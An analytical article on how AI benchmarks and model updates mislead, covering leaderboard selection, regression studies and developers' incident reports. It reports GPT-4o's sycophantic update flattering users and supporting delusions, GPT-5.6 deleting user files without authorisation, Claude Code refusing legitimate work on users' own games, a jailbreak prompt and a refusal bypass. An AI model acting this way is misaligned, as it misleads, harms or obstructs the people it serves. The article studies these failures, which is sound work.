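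"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that LMArena let some companies test unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the results they wanted. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. LMArena also shared voting data unevenly. The paper estimates that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights received a combined 29.7%.

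In one of the study's experiments, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies were rated 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. In another experiment, they trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. When that data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test.

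LMArena replied that it treated providers fairly, since any of them could submit more models for testing, and that many of the study's numbers were wrong. It also said that it published scores only for models that companies released, so a provider could not simply report its highest score from private testing. It objected most strongly to a simulation in which the researchers estimated the benefit of choosing the best of many versions. The best version may have won because it was better, and LMArena compared the simulation to calling a basketball star's shooting record unfair because he came from the same pool as the average player.

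Both sides have a point, and a simple model shows how they fit together. Suppose the true ratings of a company's private versions vary with standard deviation τ, and noise in the voting adds an error with standard deviation σ. If both follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 versions will appear to beat the average version by about

2.0 × √(τ² + σ²)

Only the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. If both standard deviations are 10 points, the winner appears to be 28 points better than average but is really 14 points better. Votes cast after the release would gradually remove the part that isn't real, but not an advantage that came from training on Arena data, because the new votes come from the same kind of visitor asking the same kind of question.

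Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. It shows that two copies of the same model can score 17 points apart, a gap that corresponds to the higher-scoring copy winning 52.4% of contests.

### Costs and headlines

Small research groups avoid repeated runs partly because of the cost. At $3.26 per task, one run of GPT-6 Astra on a 500-task benchmark would cost $1,630, and 20 runs would cost $32,600. A university team comparing ten such models at 20 runs each would need over $300,000.

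The same explanation is weak for a frontier developer. Twenty runs on each of fourteen benchmarks of that size would cost about $456,000 at list prices, which is little compared with the cost of training the model. A developer that averages its score over five trials has already paid for the data it needs to calculate pass^5, and could publish the figure by adding one column to a table.

Cost is a better excuse for not repeating very long tasks. During testing of Fable 5.2, more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a working operating system. Repeating that 20 times to measure consistency would be too expensive, but one success can't show how often similar projects would fail.

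News coverage adds another filter by favoring record scores over steady ones. An airline would value knowing that a new model still handles refunds correctly, but that would make a poor headline. Reporters do look beyond records, though. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced the model to developers with a single sentence about its speed and price, then posted the table of fourteen benchmarks thirty seconds later. Playtech's article opens by observing that cost and efficiency now matter as well as performance. The Indian Express warned readers that benchmark results don't necessarily carry over to everyday use. These reports still favor numbers that have changed since the last model. A regression would be such a change, but on launch day reporters have to rely mostly on the company's own comparisons, and the company chooses which ones to publish.

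Companies' reasons for these choices are much harder to establish. They may fear that pass^k would make their models look bad, they may be following a habit from academic papers, or few customers may ask for it. Launch pages can't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be an internal record of a company measuring consistency, disliking the result and leaving it out, or testimony from staff who took part in such a decision. Some public evidence counts against simple concealment. Meta published a table in which rivals led on half the results, and OpenAI disclosed that its own research agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks that its staff give them.

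### The case for peak scores

The best argument for publishing peak scores is that they give early warning of danger. An airline can't use an agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts, but an attacker who can recognise a success may need only one. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Developers who want to know what a malicious user could do with a model should therefore test it in its strongest configuration and count the best results. Companies use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. According to ASCII.jp, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High"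 level in its tests of whether a model can speed up AI research.

These warnings depend on someone deciding in advance what score is too high. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment call, without saying what result would have crossed the next threshold. He still agrees with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons.

Consistency matters for safety too. If a safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 39% chance of getting at least one past it. The safeguard's pass^50, the chance that it blocks all 50 attempts, is 61%, which describes this risk better than the reassuring 99% average in a launch table.

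Peak scores also show what will soon be cheap and common. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Anyone who had dismissed the early results because the models were unreliable would have been badly prepared. On LifeVal, which is closer to everyday life, a much cheaper model overtook GPT-6 Astra less than three months after OpenAI began releasing Astra. For some work, only the peak matters. Fable 5.2 agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a language that lets software check every step, so failed attempts took time but couldn't pass for a proof.

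Defenders of peak scores can also argue that customers should test reliability themselves. Only the airline knows its refund policy, how its passengers write and how serious a mistake would be. A developer's pass^20 score on another company's insurance claims would be a poor substitute for the airline's own test. Google's rollback figure is a good example of in-house measurement, since it comes from the company's engineers doing their own work.

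This is right about the final decision, but published figures like Thinkingbox's pass^20 scores would help a customer choose which models to test. Testing is also expensive for anyone who needs high reliability. At Argon's introductory cost per task, the 3,000 clean runs needed to support a claim of 99.9% reliability would cost about $6,000. A large airline would hardly notice that, but a small travel agency might, and it would have to pay again each time it changed models. People who use a chatbot through an app can't realistically run such tests, and they often don't get to decide when the model changes.

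## Studies that compare versions of the same model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to regressions in language models by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

Each version in these studies was a snapshot with its own name, and customers could choose between them. The results are therefore not proof that a model changed under an unchanged name, though they are easy to misread that way. Researchers who look for changes make one of three comparisons, which can reveal different causes.

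| Comparison | What can differ | What a customer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Two named versions | The training, and so the weights | Stay on the old version until the developer retires it |
| One alias at two dates | The version that the name points to, and how the developer serves it | Request a fixed snapshot, if there is one |
| One snapshot at two dates | The serving software and, in an app, the harness | Very little |

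### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues sent the same requests to both versions at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting the "happy" numbers in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions it answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
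| Opinion-poll questions it answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several facts from Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. On an eighth task, puzzles with coloured grids, GPT-4 improved by about two points. GPT-3.5's scores often changed in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, while its score on the Wikipedia questions fell by almost nine points.

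Some of the changes look deliberate. The June version of GPT-4 declined to answer most opinion questions on the grounds that an AI has no personal opinions. Telling the model to play an amoral chatbot, a well-known trick for getting harmful answers, worked on 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June.

The two large drops in arithmetic happened mostly because the June version ignored an instruction to reason step by step. On primes, the March version followed the instruction and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, enough for a bare "No". When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the gap on primes was much smaller, with the March version at 59.6% and the June version at 51.0%. On happy numbers, the June version then did slightly better, at 32.0% against 27.0%.

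The researchers ran GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions to measure how much of the change was ordinary variation. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference. This check covers one model and one task, but chance also could not plausibly produce a 33-point drop on 1,000 questions about primes.

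### What the critics showed

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the Princeton reliability study, objected to the first version of the paper, which asked only about prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 got 97.6% of the 500 numbers right in March and 2.4% in June. But a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero.

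Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. In their view, neither version could tell primes from composites, and only the default guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, and the table shows the results. They confirm the criticism of the June version, which answered "composite" about 99% of the time and so scored close to 50%. A simple shortcut would score almost the same as the March version's 84.0%, so that score may not reflect real skill. A model that called a number composite if it ended in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise, would be right about every prime in the test and about 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, or 84% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had blocked this shortcut by using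 only composites with no factor below 30.

This doesn't prove that the March version used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. Another answer contained the false claim that 4,323 is not divisible by 3 (3 × 1,441 = 4,323). This error fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that the model tended to list the possible divisors without trying them.

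Their other main objection was that the first version of the paper counted a program as a failure if the answer contained anything besides code, and didn't check whether the program was correct. The June version of GPT-4 had started to wrap its programs in the marks that a chat window uses to display code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4 scored 52% in March (26 of 50 problems) and 70% in June (35 of 50), a gain that could be partly luck.

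Formatting also distorted one of the apparent improvements. The March version scored 1.2% on the Wikipedia questions when run through an agent program that required answers in a particular format. In one example, GPT-4 found the right answer, but the program reported an error because it couldn't parse the reply.

The study therefore shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed enough to break applications, but not that the model lost any capability. The prompt for the coding problems had asked for "the code only", and a company that ran the replies without editing them would have seen its success rate fall from 52% to 10%, even though the programs were probably no worse. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same distinction. They argue that models get most of their capabilities from an expensive first stage of training that developers don't repeat, while cheaper later rounds of fine-tuning change which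 of those capabilities a given prompt brings out. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users needed slightly different prompts to get the old results.

Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue. He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

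### Negative flips

On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by 4.2 points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version must have given wrong answers to between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions where the March version had been right. The figure is 8.2% if no answer changed from one wrong answer to another, in which case the June version also corrected March's answers on 4.0% of the questions.

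In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who worked on image-recognition software at Amazon, proposed a measure for such losses. Their negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. In the following example, a company sends 1,000 requests to both versions of a model.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
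|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The update fixes 100 of 1,000 requests and breaks 60, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84% while the negative flip rate is 6%. Of the 800 requests that used to work, 7.5% now fail.

The negative flip rate cannot exceed the new version's error rate, which here is 16%, so it is hard to use for comparing a weak model with a strong one. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), which applies the idea to language tasks, therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new version's error rate. In this example the result is 37.5%, because the company would have avoided 60 of the new version's 160 errors by not updating.

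Yan and colleagues instead divide the share of requests that the update breaks, 6%, by the share expected if the two versions made their mistakes independently, which is 0.80 × 0.16 = 12.8%. The result is 0.06 / 0.128 = 0.47, so the update breaks about half as many requests as it would under independence.

Flips happen even without a deliberate change to the model. Yan and colleagues compared two networks that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5%. Replacing a very old network with a far more accurate one still produced a negative flip rate of 3%.

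The researchers then tried to reduce the negative flip rate during training. Their best method for a single network penalises the new network when its outputs differ from the old one's, with extra weight on the examples that the old one got right. In one test, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters. *ELODI* (2022) presents a method intended to provide the benefit of averaging while running only one network.

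These methods come from tasks with one right label and software that gives the same answer each time. A language model's answers vary between runs, so it can show negative flips without any update. If a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of a success followed by a failure is p(1 − p). Averaged over all requests, the negative flip rate of a model against itself is therefore

pass@1 − pass^2

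The refund agent that succeeds on three attempts out of five has a negative flip rate of 0.60 − 0.36 = 24% between two runs of the same version on that request. If a company finds a 6% negative flip rate after an update, it should run the old version a second time. A rate of 5% between the two runs of the old version would suggest that the update did little damage.

### Why ordinary regression tests do not carry over

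Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied how model updates affect a typical application, a filter that labels online comments as toxic or harmless. They tested five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023, using four ways of writing the instructions and two collections of text, one of 1,000 comments from general websites and one of 174 discussions between programmers. They treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update.

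Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations of update, instructions and text. Across all 80 combinations, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy improved, at least one correct label became wrong. One such label among hundreds is enough for a case to count, so the high percentage need not mean that many labels were lost.

One of three lessons Ma and colleagues draw from these results is to test groups of similar requests and raise an alarm only when a group's score falls by more than a set amount. If every label were a separate test, an update that breaks 10.9% of them would set off alarms constantly. An overall average would hide where the damage is. In the programmers' discussions, 90% of the regressions were on toxic texts, which made up less than half of the collection, so a filter could have become much worse at catching toxic texts while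 its average looked tolerable.

Results for smaller groups are noisier, however. If a model has a 90% chance of succeeding on each request in a group of 50, the difference in success rate between two runs has a standard error of 6 percentage points. A real drop of 5 points would usually go unnoticed.

Regression tests also have to include the prompt. When OpenAI moved from the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo to the June one, the filter's accuracy on general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. Both snapshots had served the same alias, so the change could have hurt or helped a company that used the alias, depending on how it phrased its prompt. A failure after an update may mean only that the prompt needs rewriting, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor interpreted GPT-4's changes.

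Tests also have to allow for answers that vary from run to run. Repeating a request helps to identify this variation, but it doesn't predict which requests an update will break. Ma and colleagues ran each request 20 times and found that 63.8% of regressions happened where the model gave the same answer every time. *ELODI* likewise reports that negative flips in image recognition include mistakes made with high confidence as well as borderline cases.

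The filter study has some of the same weaknesses as the test on primes. Only 41 of the 1,000 general comments were toxic, so a program that called everything harmless would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any model in the study. Accuracy on those comments mostly measures how well a model avoids false alarms. One update lowered accuracy on the programmers' discussions by 16.8 points on average and raised it on the general comments by 11.8. A model that had only become less inclined to call things toxic would produce both results. The researchers saw a similar pattern of regressions with a score that takes better account of rare cases. Many of the pairs of versions, though, skip intermediate versions and don't correspond to an update a typical customer would have made.

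### One alias at two dates

Customers who use an alias don't choose when to change versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in the model behind one alias. The study tested how ChatGPT responds to people who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders recorded harmful behaviour, such as flattery, escalation and treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside support.

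Researchers tested the model served under the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August data for the same name from Spiral-Bench, an existing benchmark. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

A change in the test probably doesn't explain the difference, because the equivalent name for GPT-4o gave roughly the same results on both dates. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. However, the comparison used only 14 conversations per date, and the researchers didn't repeat the test within either month to measure ordinary variation. It is also unclear from the transcripts what OpenAI changed, which could have been the weights, the standing instructions or something else in the service.

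The results from Kirgis and colleagues are a good reason to put a date on any test of an alias. A safety researcher who quoted the August figures in October would have described a model that customers no longer received. But Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that benchmarking for safety and policy is "practically for naught" if a product can change so much the next day. Users should expect change from a name ending in "latest", the GPT-4o name stayed stable, and GPT-5 changed for the better.

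The study also found that results from the API may not apply to the app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT chat window, where nearly all its users talk to it. GPT-5 showed more in the chat window than through the API, though the gap was smaller. OpenAI offers the API names for both models so that outsiders can study how they behave in ChatGPT, but a regression test that relies on those names could miss a change in the app or report one that its users never saw.

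### One snapshot at two dates

A snapshot's weights should stay the same, so any real change in its behaviour has to come from another layer, such as a fault in the serving software. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) thought they had seen such a change. They ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models through the web interface and copied out the answers by hand. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable on both days.

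Chishti and colleagues suggest that an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure was responsible, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Suppose Sonnet 4 gets this function right nine times out of ten and the researchers ask for it five times a day. The probability that it passes every time on the first day and fails at least once on the second is about 24% (0.59 × 0.41). With 25 prompts and seven models, a case like this would not be surprising. They mention that other answers also passed in one run and failed in another. The web interface also doesn't show the exact model version or whether Anthropic had edited the app's instructions overnight.

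Their comparisons between models are more useful. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable, while tasks that required data in a strict format often broke. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. These failures resemble what happened to GPT-4's code in 2023. But some of the comparisons are between a small, cheap model and a large one, and switching between those is different from updating to a new version of the same model.

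Chishti and colleagues also mix up the three comparisons. They cite the fall in the share of GPT-4's code that was directly usable, from 52% to 10%, as a change without a new version, but Chen and colleagues had compared two dated snapshots.

### Testing a model against itself

All these studies would be easier to judge if the researchers had first measured how much their results vary when nothing changes. Kaplan (2026) builds a test around this measurement in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, accepting being switched off, or passing up a chance to gain more access than a task requires. Drift is any change in these tendencies.

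The test has 30 questions for each of two tendencies, each asked in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. Another model labels each answer as acceptable or not. In what Kaplan calls a null test, each version answers everything twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. He ran this on 40 configurations of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for the questions about gaining resources or access. The two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% that chance should produce.

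Chen and colleagues reported self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, which Kaplan considers the closest published counterpart to this check. He adds that none of the earlier studies of deployed models he reviews, including theirs and that of Kirgis and colleagues, reports the smallest change it could have detected.

To count as significant at the usual 5% level, a change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a test to detect a real change 80% of the time, the change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in all. In his own test, this was about 3 percentage points for a model that almost always gave acceptable answers, between about 6.5 and 11 points for models with more varied answers, and between 11 and 23 points for the harmful requests. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions. A better grader would help much less, because most of the noise came from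 the models being tested.

Rare failures need far more data. Telling a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

Kaplan also provides some evidence on whether the same weights behave differently on different machines. The unmodified Qwen model's results varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, but these differences were no longer distinguishable from chance once he excluded answers that took no clear position.

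To check that the test detects real drift, Kaplan gave copies of Qwen and Llama extra training on answers to medical questions. Some copies saw only correct answers, some saw a mixture, and others saw only answers that were harmful in subtle ways. In a preliminary run, the average over seven tendencies showed no clear change even when all the advice was harmful. Acceptable answers to the questions about resources and access had fallen by about 18 points, but this large local change did not show in the average, as had happened with the toxicity filter.

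The effort setting mattered even more. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful and Qwen could reason before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model gave acceptable answers to the resources questions 30 points less often. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference.

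Kaplan tested two small models that he had altered on purpose, and he didn't test any developer's updates. Reasoning may hide more or fewer failures in a frontier model. Even so, a company that reruns its regression tests at high reasoning effort but serves customers at low effort to save money may miss failures that its customers will see.

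## Developers' own reports of quality drops

Researchers outside a company can see that a model's answers have changed, but without the developer's logs, servers and release history, they can rarely tell which layer of the product caused the change. Anthropic and OpenAI have investigated several waves of complaints since 2025 and published what they found. Their reports are case studies of how a model can get worse for its users after passing its tests, but they don't show how often this happens.

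### Faults in the serving software

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until late August, when they became frequent enough to prompt an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the drop in quality to three separate faults in the serving software.

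The first problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary, shorter requests to servers it was preparing for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

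Some users were affected more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. One user could have a bad conversation from start to finish while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance that at least one is misrouted. The rate also depended on where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

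The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use Google's TPU chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Opus 4.1 was affected for 56.5 hours, according to an early notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Sonnet 4 had the problem until 2 September.

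The third fault was in how the software picks each token. It normally keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%, and draws one of those at random. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips and have to be ranked across all of them. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format rounds 0.4006 and 0.4012 to the same value, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct, so different steps could rank different tokens first.

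In August 2025, Anthropic engineers fixed the cause of an earlier bug and removed their workaround for it, not knowing that the workaround had been hiding another bug. This second bug made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also came and went depending on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

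OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after it launched the model gpt-5-codex on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated them even though the company's usage figures showed no problem. The team moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off. It improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it. It also trained statistical models to test whether users were less likely to keep using Codex on particular hardware or software versions.

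The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware did slightly worse on tests, so OpenAI stopped using it. The software that restricts which tokens the model can choose had a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. When Codex runs out of room in a long conversation, it summarises the conversation and continues from the summary, and tests confirmed that its performance falls with each summary in a session. A growing share of sessions were being summarised, and users were also connecting more tools. Codex could therefore get worse for the average user without any change to the software. Tibo attributes the complaints to a combination of these changes in use and the smaller faults.

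### Changes to the product around the model

In early March 2026, users started complaining about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API.

Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high effort by default, and some users found it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. A dialog in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium, and the company restored the higher default on 7 April.

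The second change was supposed to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of the conversation so they don't have to process it again with every message, but delete the copy after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, engineers changed Claude Code to remove old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour, since the servers would have to process the conversation again anyway.

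Claude Code should have deleted older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step was lost. For example, Claude might have decided to leave a file alone because another program depended on it. A few turns later, the conversation would still show that Claude hadn't edited the file, but not why. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also made the temporary copy useless, which probably explains complaints that usage limits were running out faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

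On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. The company added an instruction to Claude Code limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no regressions. When engineers later investigated, they removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

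Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or the margin of error. If engineers run enough tests, one will show a drop by chance. But the same test showed a drop for both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Anthropic later made another change to the instructions on purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) reports that a user posted the new wording in October, and that an Anthropic employee confirmed the company had added two sentences to stop Opus 5.5 from recreating other people's games. Some developers complained that Claude Code was now refusing to work on their own games. Others said it had stopped helping with reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), which the employee's statement did not cover. A former Tom's Hardware writer who was checking his own software got past the refusals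 by switching to Opus 4.8.

### Faults that came from training

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic changed the model's weights. OpenAI began releasing it in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

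A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released. After its initial training, a model writes answers to many requests, and software scores them on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

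Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model, so it was likely to favour the same agreeable answers. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It didn't announce the update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that the release notes had too little information.

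OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, a harmless fault that lasted for months. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Answers written with the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. Training for that personality had rewarded answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit spread to answers in other styles. Some of those answers probably then became training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too.

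Soon after GPT-5.6's release on 9 July 2026, two users reported that it had deleted an entire live database and nearly all the files on a computer. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports that the incidents OpenAI investigated happened mainly when people gave Codex full access to their systems without isolating it. On Mac and Linux computers, the $HOME variable holds the location of a user's personal folder. The model tried to point the variable at a temporary folder, then sometimes deleted the personal folder by mistake. Channel 24's *Будьте обрежені* reports that OpenAI called this very rare and promised extra safeguards and a detailed report.

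Tests had partly predicted this fault. GPT-5.6's system card disclosed that in simulations the model took seriously unwanted actions, which included deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that an OpenAI manager acknowledged that some customers' existing multi-agent workflows also regressed at the launch.

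### Why internal tests missed the faults

| Fault | Layer | Duration | Share affected | Who noticed first | Tests that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Serving software | 30 days until the first fix | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at the peak | Users | Benchmarks, spot checks, trial releases |
| Claude: corrupted output | Serving software | 3 to 8 days | Not published | Users | The same |
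| Claude: faulty token selection | Serving software | About 10 to 18 days | Not published | Anthropic on Haiku 3.5, users on Opus 3 | The same |
| Codex: switching languages | Serving software | Not published | Under 0.25% of sessions | Users | Not published |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | Effort setting | 34 days | Most users | Users | None: tests had shown a slight drop |
| Claude Code: erased reasoning | Harness | 15 days | Sessions resumed after an hour | Users | Code reviews, automated tests, staff use |
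| Claude Code: length instruction | Instructions | 4 days | Not published | Anthropic | Several weeks of evaluations |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Weights | About 5 days | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | Some testers, before launch | Evaluations, trial with users |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5: goblins | Weights | At least 5 months | Not published | Users and staff | No evaluation flagged it |
| GPT-5.6: deleted files | Weights | Not published | "Very rare" | Users | None: tests had shown more unwanted actions |

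Users noticed most of these faults first. One reason is that a fault in a small share of requests barely changes a test's average score. Suppose a test normally has a 90% pass rate and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the pass rate falls by 0.7 points. A tester would need about 28,000 independent answers from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, about 100 from each period would be enough. If misrouting spoiled only a quarter of the answers that would otherwise have been right, the tester would need about 1,250 from each period even at the peak. Running the same tasks in both periods would reduce these numbers, but the test could detect the fault only if its requests passed through the faulty router.

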